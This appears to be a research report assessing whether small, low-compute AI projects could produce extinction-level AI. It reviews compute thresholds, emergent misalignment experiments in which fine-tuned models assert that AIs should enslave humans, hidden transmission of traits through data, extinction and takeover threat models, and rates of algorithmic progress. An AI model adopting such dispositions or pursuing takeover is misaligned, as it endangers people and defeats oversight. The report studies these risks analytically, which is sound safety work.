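In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker notes that better data and training methods were letting small models overtake large ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. Hooker also argues that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities would appear at which scale, and that governments had not justified the specific numbers they chose. No model then in use exceeded the US threshold of 10^26 operations, so the rule was based on a guess about future models. Hooker proposes adjusting the threshold each year based on the models released, and using an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

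Hooker's comparisons are weaker evidence about compute than they look, because they measure models by parameter count. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute as a large one trained on little. Hooker also compares newer models with older ones, so part of the difference comes from better methods.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds. But neither side wanted to judge a model's danger by compute alone.

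The later regression supports Heim and Koessler near the frontier, where they wanted regulators to look, because compute explains most of the differences between models there. It supports Hooker among smaller models, where she found most of her examples and where methods and data matter a great deal. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the first, large stage of training is now outdated. They gave it partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, but developers now rely on reinforcement learning after that stage to produce reasoning models, so counting only the first stage can miss much of what makes these models capable.

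A filter helps a regulator with few staff decide where to look first. Heim and Koessler, who argued for one, accepted that some low-compute models below it could still present significant risks, and left those to other rules.

### What training compute leaves out

A developer can make a trained model more capable by spending more compute on running it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish between letting the model reason longer in one sequence of steps and having it make many separate attempts. Longer reasoning has produced abilities on some tasks where making the model larger had stopped helping. The effect is older than language models, since AlphaGo Zero's network played far better when it could search possible moves than when it had to choose one immediately.

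Separate attempts help most when someone can recognise a good answer. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one solution (1 − 0.99^300). This works well for a mathematical proof that a computer can check, or for code that has to pass a test. Repeated attempts would help much less with deceiving a government, because there is no quick test for a good plan and each failed attempt could alert the people being deceived.

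A training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute used to run a model. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. If a small project used 10^24 FLOP to run a model with 100 billion active parameters, instead of training one, it could generate about 5 trillion tokens, enough for 50 million attempts of 100,000 tokens each.

The same compute could run many copies, which could divide up a large task and check each other's work. But copies of one model tend to share its blind spots. Hägele, Gema and colleagues tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), using OpenAI's o4-mini on difficult science questions. Averaging answers from several attempts reduced the model's erratic errors in proportion to the number of attempts, but did not reduce its consistent errors. A thousand copies can do far more work than one, but the task may still fail if none of them can do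 the hardest step.

A project that builds on someone else's model also needs much less compute of its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the compute of the original training. A regulator can account for this by adding the base model's compute to the total. Distillation is harder to count, because the student model can be an entirely new network trained on the stronger model's outputs.

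### Does a bad disposition need scale?

The extinction argument needs an AI that is able to defeat humanity and also disposed to act against it. Scale could affect these differently.

Most of the evidence on disposition comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). Afterwards the model sometimes asserted that AIs should enslave humans, or gave violent advice in reply to harmless questions. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, up from 0% before fine-tuning. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models, which suggests that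 the effect requires scale.

Emergent misalignment can also occur in small models trained on other data. Betley and colleagues also describe 2025 work by Turner and others, who produced it in chat models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, using bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines the effect in a model with 3 billion parameters.

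Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) made the most direct test of size in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They fine-tuned twelve open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code. Only two models became more misaligned from the insecure code in both of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67 with GPT-4o included. The misalignment came late in training, and in five of seven cases, stopping early prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

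When the researchers switched the training data to reckless medical advice, all twelve models became misaligned, including the small ones. Larger models still changed more, with a correlation of 0.90 between size and amount of change. So a small model could acquire a bad disposition if the training data was close enough to the behaviour the researchers were testing.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no clear relation between size and misalignment. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. Their scale runs from 0, where fine-tuning made the model no worse, to 1, where it made the model as bad as it could be.

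| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average shift towards misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 |

The extreme values may have other causes. Ministral also lost some general ability, which can look like misalignment, and the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design. The largest model here has 70 billion parameters, so these results can't contradict what Schreiber and Goldstein saw above 200 billion. They show that a 4-billion-parameter model can shift about as much as one three times its size.

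The training data seems to matter more than the size of the run. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could predict which questions would draw evil answers before any fine-tuning. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each question lay from the centre of the harmful training examples. The closer the question, the more evil the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. Changing the format of the training examples, for instance from advice to code, while keeping their content roughly halved the effect.

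Disposition can also pass from one model to another. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure-code data, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. A project that distils a stronger model may therefore give its own model dispositions the project never chose, and might not find them by reading the training data.

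### Consistent goals or erratic failures

Most of these experiments test what a model says, but an AI would have to keep working towards a bad outcome for a long time to take over the world. Betley and colleagues themselves call emergent misalignment "non-goal-directed".

Hägele and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellows programme, asked whether more capable models fail more consistently. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into bias, where a model keeps picking the same wrong answer, and variance, where its answers scatter. They measured incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

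The longer models reasoned or acted, the less consistent their errors became, whether on exam questions, programming tasks or questions about AI safety. The effect of model size depended on the difficulty of the question. In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, although that second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their ability to identify that point improved faster than their ability to keep moving towards it.

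They therefore expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a wrong goal. If they are right, extinction is less likely, provided RAND's team was also right that an AI could kill everyone only by trying to.

The study by Hägele and colleagues is evidence that size alone doesn't give a model a stable bad goal, but it is much weaker evidence about what future training will do. The tasks had correct answers that developers had trained the models to find. When developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model should get better at pursuing it, and Hägele and colleagues say they worry that most errors would then be consistent. Companies also want agents that stay on task for days, so they have a strong reason to train models to be more coherent.

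### Why a hostile weak model is not an extinction risk

The chance that a system causes human extinction is the chance that it is able to, multiplied by the chance that it would do so if able. A model with half a billion parameters would be unable to gain control of chemical plants, hide its plans from competent people or keep itself running after they tried to delete it, even if it answered every question about humanity with a threat. Its chance of being able to cause extinction is practically zero, so the chance that it does is too, however bad its disposition. Such a model could still hurt someone who followed its medical advice.

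A small project is more dangerous if it starts with a capable model that someone else trained, because giving that model a bad disposition takes very little compute. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 code examples to make DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, broadly misaligned. Even if every example were a thousand tokens long and the training used every parameter, it would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 0.3% of what the eight-chip laboratory can do in a month. If somebody released a model that was able to cause extinction, a very small project could give it the disposition to do so, even by accident. The danger would then depend on the size of the original run and on the decision to release the model.

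### Specialised biology models

Compute works least well as a measure of danger for models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Such a model can become expert at predicting or designing biological molecules without the compute a chatbot needs to learn history, law and several languages. A scaling law for English text can't be used to estimate how dangerous the model is, because errors in predicting proteins and errors in predicting sentences are not on the same scale. The large efficiency gaps on the mathematics test suggest that compute is generally a poorer guide when developers aim at one narrow skill.

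The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. A project could use ten times that much compute and still count as small in this report. If such a model made it much easier to design a dangerous pathogen, it would be dangerous despite its small training run.

The catastrophe would usually not be extinction, though. A biology model doesn't pursue goals, persuade people or run laboratories, so a person would have to want the harm and have the skill, equipment and materials to cause it. The resulting pandemic could kill millions of people, but RAND's team found that even an extremely lethal disease could leave survivors in isolated places. A group that wanted everyone dead could supply the goal that the model lacks, but it would still have to reach those survivors.

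Biology models bear more directly on the extinction argument as tools for another AI. A general system that could already deceive people and control physical equipment could use a biology model instead of learning the biology itself, so it would need somewhat less ability of its own. It would still need its other abilities, and the biology model's small training run doesn't make those easier to develop. Someone worried about pandemics should therefore not exempt biology projects for using little compute. For someone worried only about an AI that wipes out humanity on its own initiative, the general system's training matters much more.

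## How fast is the computing power needed for a given ability falling?

If methods stay the same, a model trained with a thousandth of the compute is much less capable. But developers keep finding better methods, so a small project might one day use the compute it already has to match today's largest runs. How soon this could happen depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which includes better data as well as better algorithms.

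### Compute-equivalent gains and catch-up progress

Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an older method's result. If the old method needs 10^22 FLOP and the new one gets the same result from 5 × 10^21, the gain is 2. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write the gain as a function, f(C), because it may depend on how much compute, C, the old method used:

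result of the new method with C / f(C) FLOP = result of the old method with C FLOP

If f(C) is 2 at every scale, the improvement helps runs of all sizes equally. If f(C) grows with C, the improvement is scale-dependent, and the largest runs gain the most.

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, because someone reproducing an ability knows that it is possible, may have read how the first developer did it, and can train on the stronger model's outputs. Once a large laboratory has built a dangerous model, catch-up progress determines how soon small projects can build a similar one.

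### Two ways to estimate the rate

Anson Ho, who studies algorithmic progress at Epoch AI, described the two usual methods of measuring this fall in a February 2026 newsletter. In one, a researcher picks a level of ability, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, plots their compute against their release dates, and fits a line. The slope gives the annual fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

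Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, did better on tests than the company's Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. It came out about seven and a half months later, so the fall is equivalent to about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it takes more compute to run than the older one, which offsets some of the saving in training.

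Each trend line is based on only a few models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. In early 2025, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach a certain score, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with an estimated tenth of the compute. The gap arose because xAI had used far more compute than it needed, not because methods had improved tenfold in a week. According to Epoch AI, such lines occasionally imply that the compute needed for a given score falls 30,000-fold a year.

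The other method fits a statistical model to all the data at once. A simple version is:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute) + g × years

Here b is how many points a tenfold increase in compute adds to a score, and g is how many points better methods add each year. The compute needed for a given score then falls by a factor of 10^(g/b) a year. If b is 10 and g is 5, the factor is 10^0.5, or about 3. If b is actually 5, the factor is 10, so a modest error in b can change the answer a lot.

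Parker Whitfill, an economist who also works on these estimates, objects to the assumption in models of this kind that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Some developers get far more out of their compute than others. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, the model can't separate the effects of the two on their scores. The resulting error could go in either direction, but Whitfill argued that progress might be up to nine times slower than an influential 2024 paper by Ho and others found. Ho called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

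### The estimates

Most discussions start with that 2024 paper. Ho and others measured how well hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year, halving roughly every eight months, for a 22,000-fold gain over the period. The figure is now dated, since the data end before reasoning models appeared, and it covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

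A second threefold estimate, from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), is for the cost of running models, so it doesn't confirm the 2024 figure for training. The paper collected the prices of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Some of this came from competition between sellers and from cheaper chips. To remove the effect of competition, the paper looked at open-weight models, which carry little markup because anyone can host them. It then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year.

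The fastest estimates are for catch-up progress. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), Scher fitted lines to models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an index that averages ten tests. The compute needed for a given score fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average that gave more weight to the lines Scher trusted most. Scher treated neither number as final and, after considering other evidence, expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

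Ho's own best guess in 2026 was that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, counting all stages of training together, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho warned that this guess might change from day to day. Ho also gives a comparison that is easier to check. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Ho's employer, Epoch AI, used the relationship between compute and scores in OpenAI's older models to estimate from this comparison that the compute needed fell two- to fivefold a year.

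Several other recent figures are lower than Ho's. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists an estimate of 3.5-fold a year, from work by Whitfill and others on the length of tasks that models can complete. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a figure of about sixfold for modern models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates, giving the most weight to inference, and gets 2.5-fold, with a range from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Tadepalli notes that the published sources disagree by an order of magnitude.

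### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about whose progress to count. Mertens and colleagues found both a slow rate and a fast one in their data on 809 models. Over about two and a half years, methods that spread through the whole field made training 7.5 times more efficient, or about 2.3-fold a year. Over the same period, the compute needed to reach some modest scores fell by up to 8,000-fold, or about 40-fold a year. The larger figure follows the models that reached each score with the least compute, so it also includes whatever the most efficient developers did differently and whatever made their best individual models unusually good, which an average across the field leaves out.

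The measured rate also depends on the test. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest scores developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted these upper limits to older models and checked them against newer ones. The limits barely moved on four of six tests, but kept rising in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with a tenfold annual fall in the compute needed for every ability, and it suggests that progress is fastest on skills developers deliberately train for.

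Better data probably explains much of the progress that people attribute to algorithms, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages, but now they filter heavily, pay experts to write examples, and generate text with other models. Millidge also thought that changes to the algorithms themselves had begun to contribute more by 2025 than they had from 2022 to 2024. Distillation gives the most striking savings. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute Google had already spent on BERT itself.

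Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides progress into five kinds:

- changes to the core learning algorithm, such as the network's design;
- methods that let a model handle long texts;
- adjustments that make training run faster on particular hardware;
- better data, including distillation;
- changes such as reinforcement learning, which add new abilities and are hard to express as savings on old ones.

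Byrnes guesses that the first kind of improvement has made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and a 2022 correction to how developers balanced model size against data. Adjustments for hardware can bring a large one-time gain, but that gain is limited because a chip can't exceed its peak speed. Byrnes has never trained a language model and presents all this as an outsider's view.

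As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Nanochat costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this might combine a 6-fold gain from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from hardware adjustments and 8-fold from better data. Without the cheaper hardware, the fall is 100-fold, or slightly less than twofold a year. The individual factors are guesses, but the total is based on the training costs of actual models. It shows that the cost of an ability need not fall tenfold every year, even when developers have been reproducing that ability for years.

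### How long a thousandfold fall takes

Suppose a frontier model takes 10^27 FLOP to train today. A project with 10^24 FLOP could match it once the compute needed had fallen a thousandfold. The time this takes is:

years = log(1,000) / log(annual factor)

A 1,000-fold fall would take about 6.3 years at threefold a year, 3 years at tenfold and about 1.7 years at 60-fold. The eight-chip laboratory, with 8 × 10^21 FLOP a month, needs a 125,000-fold fall, which would take longer at each of these rates.

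Both calculations assume that the project's budget never grows, but a small project's compute could grow as fast as that of the largest runs, which has increased fivefold a year. If better methods also cut the compute needed to a third each year, the gap between the project and today's frontier model would shrink by a factor of 15 a year.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Budget fixed at 10^24 FLOP | Budget fixed at 8 × 10^21 FLOP | Budget always a thousandth of the largest run |
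|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 10.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 5.1 years | 1.8 years |
| 20-fold | 2.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.9 years | 1.2 years |

These are the times needed to match today's frontier model. By then, frontier models will have improved through better methods and more compute. The times also don't show whether a model trained on 10^27 FLOP is dangerous. If the first dangerous model is trained two years from now and takes 10^28 FLOP, the time a small project needs to match it should be counted from that date, and the compute gap it has to close will be ten times as large.

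The difference between the rows matters a lot for regulators, because a limit on training compute that is safe today might need lowering within a year or two if the fast estimates are right. Barnett adds that as the limit falls, clusters that nobody monitors become large enough to train a dangerous model.

### Gains that depend on scale

All these calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by trying to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 paper.

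They started with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to see how much worse it performs. In a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced newer components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the components made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that shapes each layer's output, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way to represent word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, changing where the network rescales its internal values by 1.87, and a better rule for updating the parameters by 1.67. The choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of those updates at each stage of training, changed efficiency by less than 5%.

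The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold combined gain, but making all four changes together gave only a 1.33-fold gain. With the earlier switch to the transformer included, the predicted gain is 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the Model T. A test that swaps one part at a time can therefore exaggerate that part's contribution.

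Some inventions were too hard to test at this size, so the researchers took estimates from other studies: factors of 2 for models that activate only part of the network for each token, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. These brought the combined factor to about 76, which left a further factor of 290 to explain.

Next, they varied the amount of compute. They compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that processes text one token at a time. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. The final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute, C:

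transformer: loss above the floor = 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: loss above the floor = 39.7 / C^0.067

The transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal gives the ratio of the compute an LSTM needs to the compute the transformer uses. This ratio grows with the transformer's compute to the power of about 0.39 (0.093 / 0.067 − 1), so each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies it by about 2.4. In the experiments, the ratio was 7.9 for fairly weak models and 29 for better ones. Extending the curves to the size of the largest runs in 2017 gives a ratio of about 77.

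A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer, so the newer components help small and large runs by about the same factor.

The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. By their formula, a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times more text. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers found that model size and text should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. The old advice wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the effect of this change from DeepMind's formula, without running an experiment,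 and assumed that developers had followed the old advice until 2022.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended all these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable training run in 2023. At that size, the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, the correction for a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else for a 2.6-fold gain, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, they compared them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total and the switch to transformers alone makes up 72%.

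This reconstruction gives a gain of about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, which still falls short of the 22,000-fold total by a factor of 6.5. Better data, inventions left out of the reconstruction or errors in the curves might explain the gap. If the reconstruction is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of new ideas was developers using one big idea in ever larger runs.

The measured rate of progress therefore also depends on the baseline. Suppose every developer used today's best kind of transformer and from now on only increased their compute. Compared with LSTMs, their methods would seem to improve by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over them grows with compute, but compared with an ordinary transformer, they wouldn't improve at all. Small projects today already use transformers, so they can't gain by switching to them.

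### Progress at a fixed scale

In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), the research organisation Forethought considered how fast methods would have improved if training runs had never grown. It used an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which estimated a 21,400-fold gain as compute grew historically. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was only 155-fold. The later version of the paper lowered the first figure to 3,360-fold, which narrows the contrast.

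Forethought treated these gains as progress from 2017 to 2025, which gave doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. But *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) dates the 155-fold gain to 2012–2023, or 1.58-fold a year, which is a doubling every 18 months. At that rate, the computing power needed for a given ability takes about 15 years to fall a thousandfold.

Gundlach then checked the rate against the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Every record is fully documented. Gundlach estimates that the compute needed fell about 30-fold between 2019 and 2026, or 1.6-fold a year. Contestants all use the same data, so this estimate leaves out gains from better data. A rough allowance for those gains raises it to 300-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year.

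The close match between 1.58 and 1.6 is partly luck, as Gundlach acknowledges. For 2019 to 2023, the years both sources cover, the earlier experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain, while the speedrun implies a 6.77-fold gain. Some of the speedrun's tricks may work only on small models, and the earlier experiments may have missed some inventions. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a much larger fall in the computing power needed to reach GPT-2's loss, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates of the total fall therefore differ by a factor of more than 20, even for one of the field's most studied models.

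*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is the most direct test of how much better data and better methods each contributed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Over the six years, better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. When they compared the 2019 recipe and text directly with those of 2025, the compute needed fell 1.57-fold a year.

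They list several reasons why this is lower than the usual threefold. Their runs may be too small for some improvements to show. They used only public recipes and text, and didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning. Better recipes may also matter most for making very large runs possible, since those tend to break down in ways that small ones don't. Careful text filtering may instead help small models most, because large models have room to learn from lower-quality text too.

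### What this means for small projects

If most algorithmic improvements depend on scale, a fixed limit on training compute stays effective for longer. Forethought reads the evidence as suggesting that a hard cap on the size of training runs would work better than people had thought, so there would be less need to ban research on algorithms as well. But if governments let training runs keep growing, algorithmic progress would be difficult to hold back, because scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as runs get larger.

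But the "small" runs in these experiments are much smaller than what a funder or regulator would call small. The fixed scale of 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit for a small project. A run of 10^24 FLOP is nearly 80 times the size of the 2023 runs for which Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3,360-fold gain. Even the eight-chip laboratory's 8 × 10^21 FLOP is more than half the size of those runs. Projects like these have already received most of the benefit of the transformer, so they may progress faster than the rate measured for tiny models.

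Scale-dependence has a clearer effect on the gap between small projects and the frontier. By the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is about 15 times greater in a run with a thousand times more compute ((10^0.39)^3). The next invention of this kind would let small projects reach any fixed level of ability sooner, but the largest laboratories would gain much more, so small projects would fall further behind.

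This estimate is uncertain because it relies on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the original experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP for LSTMs, but the paper extrapolated to runs of up to 10^23, a million times larger. The revised version stops at about 10^22, still 100,000 times larger than the experiments. Over that range, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without fixing the curves at that point, it ranged from 17 to more than two million. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the progress in every case, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

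Researchers also spent years learning how to scale up transformers, but hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a larger exponent, which would shrink the transformer's advantage in large runs. And the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Ho notes that models then improved a good deal in a year when training compute barely grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Forethought suspects that the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models also works best at large scale, because developers can't reward a model's successes until it sometimes succeeds. Forethought found no study that settles the question.

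Gundlach and colleagues conclude from experiments that smaller developers have gained less from better algorithms, but Mertens and colleagues studied finished models and found the largest effects of technical progress below the frontier. Both can be right, because the experiments hold the data fixed and exclude distillation, whereas a real small developer can download an open-weight model, copy a published data pipeline and train on a stronger model's answers. Those shortcuts work only after someone else has paid for the large run, so they speed up catch-up progress without making it easier for a small project to reach an ability that no model has yet.

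The rates of 1.6-fold a year are therefore too slow for estimating when small projects could copy an existing frontier model, because they leave out the methods a copier would rely on most. Scher's 60-fold is probably too fast, because a few unusual models can change the slope of the lines it is based on. Ho's tenfold is a reasonable middle figure. It puts the thousandfold fall about three years away, though its 80% range runs from less than two years to ten. The rate is likely to be slower for a small project reaching a new ability unaided, perhaps two to threefold a year, which means a wait of six to ten years.

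Automated research could make all these estimates out of date, because they describe years when people did most of the work. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI kept accelerating its own development with no additional chips or human researchers. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger. Much of the past improvement in data came from trying different collections of text and measuring the results, which AI could take over early. If automation doubled the pace Ho estimated, the thousandfold fall would take eighteen months instead of three years.

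## Could a small team build a dangerous AI first by finding a better method?

Most estimates of algorithmic progress describe gradual improvement in methods that developers already use. A small project could catch up with the largest laboratories much sooner if it found a different kind of learning algorithm that needed little compute from the start. It might then develop a dangerous AI before they did.

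In Eliezer Yudkowsky's early scenario, a small team builds a program that looks unimpressive and needs very little computing power. The program improves its own code, each improved version does the same, and within days, weeks or perhaps months it becomes superintelligent in a world that has made no preparations. People discussing the scenario called this sudden rise "foom". Yudkowsky didn't expect hardware to be an obstacle. Steven Byrnes quotes him in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) as saying that human ingenuity might eventually fit general intelligence onto a home computer from 1995, though getting close could take a hundred years or a thousand.

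The idea went out of fashion as language models improved by getting bigger. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has long debated the subject with Yudkowsky, called it "improbable and crazy" to expect superintelligence from a small group instead of a large industry. Byrnes revived the idea in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement". Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks the right algorithm would be enough, without the AI having to improve itself. He guesses that over 95% of people working on AI safety disagree with him and expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence.

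### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes doesn't expect language models ever to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), however much training they get. By AGI he means AI that can carry out ambitious projects without human help, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue, as groups of people can. He states this expectation as a belief and doesn't argue for it at length. One reason he gives is that language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, which lets them learn a lot quickly but leaves it unclear how they could go far beyond what people already know.

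Byrnes cites the human brain as evidence that a better method exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with a similar structure, and Byrnes believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to fit in the genome, which is small, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet this one design enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which they needed on the African savannah. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers could write down if they understood it. They don't understand it yet. Theories of the cortex contradict each other, and the simulations that test them have no practical use.

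People also seem to learn from less experience than machines do. In Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the journalist reports learning to drive in little more than fifty supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered over 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The fifty hours leave out the years a teenager has already spent learning to see and move, but counting those years doesn't close the gap, because Waymo's driving adds up to hundreds of human lifetimes.

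Byrnes also argues that the jump to superintelligence would be fast. A language model can be useful early because it copies people, but a brain-like system would start with nothing, like AlphaGo Zero, and would have to work out language and ideas largely for itself. He thinks any obstacle between such a system and superintelligence would also have stopped it from doing anything impressive that language models can't. Once it could do such things, its developers might need only 0–30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. They could make the network larger, run it faster, copy it and combine what the copies learned. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast built on language models, has millions of person-years of research for the same progress.

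He therefore expects the method to go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence within two years at most. It could take no time at all if a single training run passed both points. He says someone will find the method in "probably 5 to 25 years".

### How much computing a brain does

Byrnes's 2023 post estimates what it would take to run such a system. It builds on a report by Joe Carlsmith, who also wrote the six-premise version of the extinction argument. Carlsmith's "mechanistic method" counts the electrical pulses, or spikes, that brain cells send each other across junctions called synapses:

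FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

Carlsmith allowed for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each spike. The lowest values give 10^13 FLOP per second and the highest give 10^17.

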